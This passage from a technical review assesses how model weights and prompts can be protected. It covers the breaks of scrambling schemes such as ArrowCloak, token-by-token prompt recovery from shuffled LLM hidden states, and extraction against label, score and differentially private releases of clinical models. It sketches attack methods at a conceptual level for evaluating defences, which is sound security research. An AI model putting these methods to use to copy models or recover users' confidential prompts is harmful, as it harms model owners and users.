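Wang and colleagues proposed a repair called ArrowCloak, which adds a multiple of one secret vector $v$ to every column before shuffling:

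$$\tilde w_i = p_i w_i + q_i v$$

This changes the directions, and the protected part can undo the change with little computation because it only has to multiply the input by one extra vector. The paper's own attack then did only slightly better than queries alone.

The repair was broken about a year later, in August 2026. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang et al., 2026) pointed out that all the added terms lie along the same line. A singular value decomposition of the scrambled matrix finds that line, because the mask is much larger than anything else in the matrix. In the layers measured, the estimate was at most 0.032 degrees off. The attacker removes the component along the line from every column and matches what is left to the public model. Without queries or training data, the attack recovered 99.92% to 100% of the column order, and the rebuilt classifiers gave the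 same label as the originals on 94% to 99.5% of test inputs.

They also tried masks with more directions on a text classifier whose hidden states have 768 entries. With 64 directions, the rebuilt model agreed with the original on 96% of inputs. With 512, it agreed on 48%, no better than guessing between two classes, but the attack still recovered 99.98% of the column order. Such large masks also require much more computation in the protected part, which defeats the purpose of splitting the model.

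Wang and colleagues based their case for ArrowCloak's security on learning with errors, a hard problem on which much modern cryptography relies. Such an argument must show that anyone who can break the scheme could also solve the hard problem. As Liu and colleagues explain, Wang and colleagues only rewrote the scheme's equations to look like learning with errors. The proof for canonical tensor trains does meet this requirement, because it turns any attack on the published cores into an attack on the function.

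Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, then attacked a whole family of schemes together. They showed that any efficient combination of reordering, rescaling, low-rank masks $L$ and sparse masks $S$, which alter only a few entries, can be written as

$$\widetilde W = (W + S + L)\,D\,\Pi$$

where $D$ rescales the columns and $\Pi$ reorders them. This is a standard form for the scrambling, whereas a tensor train's canonical form is a standard form for the model. Their attack compares several differently scrambled copies of the same matrix, which the device owner collects as the protected part changes its keys. Each copy has a different low-rank mask, so one copy reveals directions that another hides. Changing the keys more often can therefore weaken the protection.

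The table gives the accuracy of the stolen models relative to that achieved by an attacker who ignores the scrambled weights. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the last column shows the most an attacker could gain in each study.

| Study | Protection | Scrambled weights | Unprotected weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Five earlier schemes | 1.67 | 1.70 |
| Wang and colleagues | ArrowCloak | 1.10 | 1.70 |
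| Zhou and colleagues | ArrowCloak | 1.45 | 1.46 |
| Zhou and colleagues | All four operations combined | 1.44 | 1.46 |
| Zhou and colleagues | New repair | 1.00 | 1.46 |

ArrowCloak looked almost perfect against the attack it was designed to stop but nearly useless against a later one. *LoRO* (Xiong et al., 2025) had reported that its low-rank mask reduced model stealing to 0.94 times the baseline. The later attack also defeated this mask, with model stealing at 1.45 times the baseline.

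The repair by Zhou and colleagues mixes several columns, and several rows, so that no exposed column corresponds to a single original one. They tested it only against their existing attack, without adapting the attack to the repair, and they do not claim that it is secure in general. Given what happened to ArrowCloak, the 1.00 is weak evidence that the repair is secure. *SLIM*, by Wang, Guan and colleagues, offers another design and describes the trade-off between schemes with security guarantees, which lose time to frequent exchanges with the protected hardware, and fast schemes, which are insecure.

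### Language models that run on scrambled hidden states

Scrambling can also help keep a user's confidential prompt secret from the company running a large language model. Cryptographic methods can do this, but they are thousands of times slower than running the model normally, largely because of its non-linear steps. Schemes such as *PermLLM* (2024) therefore shuffle the hidden states and reveal them to one of the parties, which can then compute those steps directly. The shuffling is meant to keep that party from learning the prompt.

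The designers relied on the number of possible shuffles. A hidden state with 1,000 entries has 1,000! orderings, roughly $10^{2567}$, as Ritual's *Breaking Permutation Security in LLM Inference* recounts. But an attacker can match a shuffled state to a token's hidden state by sorting both, without finding the right ordering. For example, the hidden state (0.7, −1.2, 0.4) and its shuffled version (0.4, 0.7, −1.2) both sort to (−1.2, 0.4, 0.7).

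In *Hidden No More*, Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) recovered prompts from their hidden states by guessing one token at a time. The attacker runs the model on every possible first token, keeps the one whose hidden state matches the observed one, then does the same for the second token, and so on. This works because each hidden state in these models depends only on the tokens up to that point, and different prompts almost never produce the same one. For a 50-token prompt and a vocabulary of 100,000, the attacker needs at most five million guesses, compared with $10^{250}$ possible prompts.

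An earlier version, *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (2025), gives detailed results for hidden states without shuffling. The attack used the model's own predictions to try likely tokens first, which cut the search to about 100 guesses per position and about two minutes per prompt. Across two models and six depths, it recovered 99.7% to 100% of 1,000 prompts without error. Extended versions nearly perfectly undid all three kinds of shuffling that the schemes used. The basic attack requires the model's weights, so the risk is clearest for models that anyone can download.

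Adding noise to the hidden states did not reliably stop the attack either. Thomas and colleagues propose dividing the tokens among several parties so that no party sees the hidden states of the whole prompt. *Cascade* (2025) reports that this is up to 100 times faster than cryptographic methods, but the approach lacks their rigorous guarantees.

### What carries over to tensor trains

The clearest parallel is in how people tested the scrambling. Developers of the hardware schemes had shown that scrambled weights were useless as a starting point for training a copy. Wang and colleagues confirmed that such copies reached only 0.62 to 0.68 times the accuracy of those made without the weights. However, an attacker could recover nearly everything from the same weights by comparing column directions. The clinical study's attack on randomised cores, which scored 0.512, was like the first test because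 it used the entries as they stood. The sums of squares that random rotations preserve are the tensor-train counterpart of the column directions.

The owner of a tensor train can remove such leftovers more easily than the designer of a hardware scheme. Protected hardware has to undo the scrambling for every input, so mixing all the columns thoroughly loses the speed gained by splitting the model. In a tensor train, the random matrices cancel inside the published file, so the owner can put the cores in canonical form and apply a full random matrix at every link without slowing the model down.

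Several scrambled copies of a hardware-protected matrix can reveal weights that one copy hides. Randomised copies of one tensor train all compute the same function, so extra copies reveal nothing more if the owner starts from the canonical form each time. If the owner uses rotations alone, every copy has the same sums of squares, so issuing new copies will not hide those sums.

The comparison with a public base model applies only partly here. A surrogate built by TT-RSS has not been fine-tuned from a public tensor train, so an attacker has no original cores to match it against. The attacker can use shadow surrogates for a similar purpose, by putting them and the published file in canonical form and looking for the closest match. Publishing a new version after adding patients creates a more direct risk, because anyone can compare the two versions' outputs to see what the new patients changed.

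The hardware schemes are also meant to keep the working model secret, whereas a published tensor train must work for everyone who downloads it. The schemes' scrambled weights are useless without the key in the protected hardware, so an attacker who recovers a working model defeats them.

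## Limiting what the outputs reveal, and what it costs

Randomising a tensor train's cores leaves its outputs unchanged, so an owner needs another way to limit what the outputs reveal. The owner can restrict the answers by returning labels instead of scores, making the scores coarser or noisier, or limiting the number of queries. These restrictions work only while the owner runs the model, because anyone who has the file can compute exact scores as often as they like. The owner can also change the model before releasing it, by binning its scores before the tensor-train conversion or adding noise during training, and these changes also affect what someone with the file can learn. Of these measures, only noise that meets the definition of differential privacy gives the patients a formal guarantee.

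### Labels instead of scores

Withholding scores is easy for the owner, but users lose information. A service that returns only labels would give the same label, non-responder, to patients with LORIS scores of 0.43 and 0.05, although their prospects are very different.

How much protection this buys depends on the size of the model. Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü (2026), in *HE-OFT*, copied linear classifiers that took 768 features from a public neural network. With scores, 769 answers gave an exact copy. With labels, a copy that agreed with the original on 90% of inputs took about 12,000 queries for a classifier with four classes and 200,000 for one with 77. Their results roughly fit

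$$Q \approx \frac{0.4\,P}{s}$$

where $Q$ is the number of queries, $P$ is the number of parameters and $s$ is the share of inputs on which the copy may disagree. For a logistic regression with 22 parameters, this would mean about 90 labels for 90% agreement and 900 for 99%. The rule comes from much larger classifiers, so it is only a rough guide here, and Kanpak and colleagues point out that a more skilful attacker would need fewer queries.

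Labels can also expose individual training records. The HAMP defence hides a model's confidence scores but does not change its labels. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) reproduces an attack on HAMP that uses the model's labels for 18 slightly shifted or mirrored versions of an image. The attack identified 28.5% of the training images while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of the others. The targets were deliberately mislabelled images, which are unusually easy to detect, but the result shows that hiding scores does not guarantee that membership stays private.

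A label service should not return counterfactuals (for each query, the nearest input of the opposite class) either. In tests with logistic regressions on seven datasets, *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (2026) found that the copy's error fell roughly exponentially with the number of queries when each label came with a counterfactual.

### Coarser or noisier answers

Rounding the scores of a logistic regression makes an attacker send more queries but doesn't hide the coefficients, and recent work suggests that rounding doesn't reliably protect neural networks either. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) rounded a layer's outputs to four decimals. The attack's score for recovering the directions of the weights was 0.33 with its usual step between queries. The score rose to 0.92 with a step 30 times as long, which changes the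 outputs by much more than the rounding does. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) concludes that limiting precision does not generally prevent extraction, since some attacks need only labels.

Random noise makes a classifier less accurate for honest users. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Caliber*, added noise to the logits of an image classifier until its accuracy fell from 64% to 47%. The accuracy of copies trained on its answers fell less, from about 60% to about 50%. Repeating each query 16 times and averaging the answers brought a copy back to 60.4%, against 60.5% without the defence. Repetition doesn't help if the service gives the same noisy answer to the same input, but the attacker can use slightly different inputs. Wang and colleagues describe the method as a way to make extraction more expensive, and would apply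 it only to accounts that look suspicious.

Noise would protect a logistic regression less well, because the attacker can fit one set of coefficients to the noisy logits of many different patients, and the errors average out without repeated queries.

Flipping labels at random has the same weakness. If a service gives one patient in ten the wrong label, an attacker who takes the majority of 15 independent answers to the same query will still be wrong only about once in 30,000 times. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that repeating queries defeats any such scheme if each answer is more likely to be right than wrong by some fixed margin. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025) also found that flipping 10% of labels did not stop its label-only attack on another kind of network.

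### Query limits

Kanpak and colleagues prefer query limits to noise, because an honest client may send one query while a copier sends 100,000. In one of their tests, random labels reduced the four-class service's accuracy to 37%, worse than always naming the most common class, but a copy still matched the underlying classifier on 77% of inputs. A query limit has to account for clients who pool their answers. To keep a copy made by nine colluding clients below 90% agreement with that classifier, the service could allow each client only about 1,300 queries.

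No practical query limit would protect a model as small as LORIS. Precise scores for 22 inputs are enough to solve for the coefficients, and the cohort attack used the answers for only 100 patients. An ordinary clinic could send that many queries. The US standards institute NIST (2025) also warns that motivated and well-resourced attackers can get around query limits and systems that detect suspicious queries.

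### Binning scores before the conversion

In the tensor-train defence, the owner bins the original model's scores only once, before TT-RSS fits the cores to them. A surrogate fitted to two bins, which are equivalent to labels, can still return a score such as 0.61. The discretisation level $b$ controls what the surrogate learns from the original, but an attacker's view of the surrogate depends on the access level.

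The table shows the cohort attack's Hamming scores and the loss in AUC for models trained in a single run. AUC measures how reliably a model scores responders above non-responders, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The figures for Cho1, the largest cohort, come from models whose training data included Cho1. Those for Cho2 come from models trained on Cho1 alone, so they measure performance on new patients.

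| Original model | Bins | Label attack | Score attack | AUC, Cho1 | AUC, Cho2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | not converted | 0.818 | 0.913 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| | 2 | 0.667 | 0.823 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| | 6 | 0.754 | 0.860 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| | 10 | 0.769 | 0.871 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Neural network | not converted | 0.738 | 0.861 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| | 2 | 0.576 | 0.618 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| | 6 | 0.625 | 0.827 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
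| | 10 | 0.654 | 0.822 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Increasing the number of bins from two to six raises the AUC by 0.03 to 0.05. For the neural network, it also raises the score attack's result from 0.618 to 0.827, most of the way back to its level against the unprotected network. Increasing the number from six to ten changes little. Someone who chooses this defence for privacy should therefore use two bins.

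Binning limits the information in each answer much more than the total across all answers. With two bins, an answer holds one bit, but TT-RSS can request 110,000 answers, and 22 coefficients stored at 64 bits each need only 1,408 bits. Although many of the answers are redundant, labels can reveal everything about a logistic regression with continuous inputs except the overall scale of its coefficients. Pareja Monturiol and colleagues compare $b$ to the strength setting in differential privacy, but no theorem connects $b$ to how much leaks.

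### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change what a randomised procedure produces. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two data sets that differ by one patient. A training procedure $\mathcal{A}$ has strength $\varepsilon$ if, for every set of possible results $\mathcal{S}$,

$$P[\mathcal{A}(D) \in \mathcal{S}] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[\mathcal{A}(D') \in \mathcal{S}]$$

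If an attacker starts with even odds on whether a patient was in the training set, then by the definition they can guess correctly with probability at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$. This bound is 52% for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 73% for $\varepsilon = 1$ and 99.995% for $\varepsilon = 10$.

For logistic regression, the usual methods add noise to the quantity that training minimises or to the finished coefficients. For neural networks, the usual method is DP-SGD, which caps each patient's influence on every training step and adds noise to the step. Its guarantee also allows a small probability of failure, set to one in 10,000 in the clinical study.

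The guarantee covers labels, scores and parameters, because nothing computed from the trained model can weaken it. It would still hold after conversion to a tensor train, as long as the conversion did not use the training data again. Pivots taken from the training patients would break this condition. The means and standard deviations used to rescale the inputs would also break it, unless the owner protects them as well.

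Differential privacy protects the training data, so, as NIST notes, it does not stop anyone from copying the model. It also protects whole cohorts much less than individuals, because the bound for a group of $k$ patients uses $k\varepsilon$ in place of $\varepsilon$. For the 35 Kato patients, even $\varepsilon = 0.1$ becomes 3.5, which allows an attacker to be right up to 97% of the time. Limiting this to 73% would require $\varepsilon$ of about 0.03. The results below therefore measure how well noise resists one cohort attack, and the formal bound does not explain them.

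| Model | $\varepsilon$ | Label attack | Score attack | AUC, Cho1 | AUC, Cho2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.1 | 0.531 | 0.535 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| | 1 | 0.571 | 0.581 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| | 10 | 0.716 | 0.784 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| | 100 | 0.766 | 0.861 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Neural network | about 0.2 | 0.522 | 0.619 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| | about 1 | 0.509 | 0.642 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| | about 10 | 0.592 | 0.666 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
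| | no noise | 0.620 | 0.737 | 0.74 | 0.72 |

At $\varepsilon = 1$, the attack on logistic regression and the model itself both perform close to chance. At $\varepsilon = 10$, the model is nearly as good as the original, but the formal limit on identifying a patient is so close to 100% that it guarantees almost no protection.

The trade-off is not always this severe. Kanpak and colleagues cite an image classifier, built with the help of a pretrained network, that lost only 0.6 percentage points of accuracy at $\varepsilon = 1$. The clinical models were trained on at most about 2,300 patients, and hiding one person in a small data set takes relatively more noise.

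### Comparing the clinical defences

Pareja Monturiol and colleagues say that using two bins gives protection comparable to differential privacy with $\varepsilon$ between 1 and 10. This is right for labels from a logistic regression, since 0.667 lies between 0.571 and 0.716. It overstates the protection for scores, where the surrogate's 0.823 falls between the results for $\varepsilon = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 100$. Anyone who has the published file can compute these scores.

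For a logistic regression whose parameters the owner intends to publish, differential privacy at $\varepsilon = 10$ did better than the tensor train in this study. The score attack reached 0.784 against the differentially private model, lower than against any of the three surrogates. The model's AUC was higher than the surrogates' on Cho1 and Cho2, and within 0.02 of theirs on the other four cohorts.

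For neural networks, the two-bin tensor train did better than noise at $\varepsilon \approx 10$. The score attack reached 0.618 with the tensor train and 0.666 with noise, and the AUC on new patients was 0.69 instead of 0.63. Noise strong enough to match the tensor train's leakage reduced the AUC to 0.59.

The comparisons between noise and tensor trains also reflect other differences in training. The private logistic regressions used a different fitting algorithm and only one type of penalty. The private networks trained for half as many passes through the data and had a cap on each patient's influence. Even without noise, these changes to the networks reduced the score attack's result from 0.861 to 0.737 and lowered AUC on new patients by only 0.02, though they provide no privacy guarantee. The researchers suggest that the tiny amount of noise at $\varepsilon = 100$ explains the slightly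 lower leakage of logistic regression, but the different training settings may explain it instead.

Noise also does harm that AUC doesn't measure. Doctors can use LORIS because patients with higher scores are more likely to respond. Pareja Monturiol and colleagues checked whether this held for one model of each kind. In the ordinary logistic regression, patients scoring below 0.25 had less than a 10% chance of responding, and those scoring above 0.71 had more than a 50% chance. In a six-bin tensor train, the thresholds were 0.15 and 0.76, and the chance of response still rose steadily with the score. With differential privacy at $\varepsilon = 10$, the relationship was uneven, no range of scores identified unlikely responders, and only scores above 0.90 identified likely ones. Another draw of the noise could give a different pattern, so the model's owner would have to recheck how scores relate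 to response after each private training run.

### Choosing by what is released

The table gives the best attack result on single-run models for each kind of release. For the unprotected logistic regression, the figure is the same for score access and parameter access because precise scores reveal the coefficients. All the figures are lower bounds, since better attacks may exist.

| Release | What the owner can do | Logistic regression: unprotected | Two bins | $\varepsilon = 10$ | Neural network: unprotected | Two bins | $\varepsilon \approx 10$ |
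|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label service | Limit queries and withhold counterfactuals | 0.818 | 0.667 | 0.716 | 0.738 | 0.576 | 0.592 |
| Score service | Limit queries; rounding only slows an attacker | 0.933 | 0.823 | 0.784 | 0.861 | 0.618 | 0.666 |
| Parameters | Put a tensor train in canonical form, then randomise it | 0.933 | 0.823 | 0.784 | 0.861 | 0.618 | 0.666 |

The last two rows are identical because randomisation can at best reduce parameter access to score access. Hosting a two-bin surrogate and returning only its labels gives more protection than publishing the same surrogate as a file, but the owner has to keep the service running.

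Pareja Monturiol and colleagues advise against publishing coefficients averaged over cross-validation, and this advice still applies whatever the form of release. Averaging would also undermine differential privacy, since the noise from separate runs cancels. In their 20 repetitions of threefold cross-validation, each patient's data enter 40 of the 60 runs. If every run had $\varepsilon = 1$, the guarantee for the average, by simple addition, would be only $\varepsilon = 40$. An owner who needs to combine models can add the noise when combining them. PATE, which the researchers recommend considering, adds noise to the models' combined votes.

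### Adding noise before the conversion

Pareja Monturiol and colleagues also propose, but have not tested, adding differentially private noise to the original model's outputs instead of binning them, then building the tensor train from the noisy outputs. The surrogate would inherit the differential privacy guarantee, and the owner would not have to retrain the original.

The number of queries is the main difficulty, because every noisy answer uses up part of the privacy budget. If 110,000 answers share a total of $\varepsilon = 10$ equally, each gets about 0.00009 by simple addition. More careful accounting raises this to about 0.005, if the guarantee is allowed to fail with a probability of one in 10,000. Each answer would still be extremely noisy, and it is not known whether the least-squares fit could average out enough of the noise. The owner would also have to prove a limit on how much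 one patient's data can change the original model's scores, because that limit determines how much noise each answer needs.

Training the original model with differential privacy and then converting it avoids the problem, because the conversion can query the model any number of times without using more of the privacy budget. The clinical study did not test this combination either. It would be worth trying on neural networks, with pivots from outside the training set, because the two-bin conversion greatly reduced their leakage without any noise.
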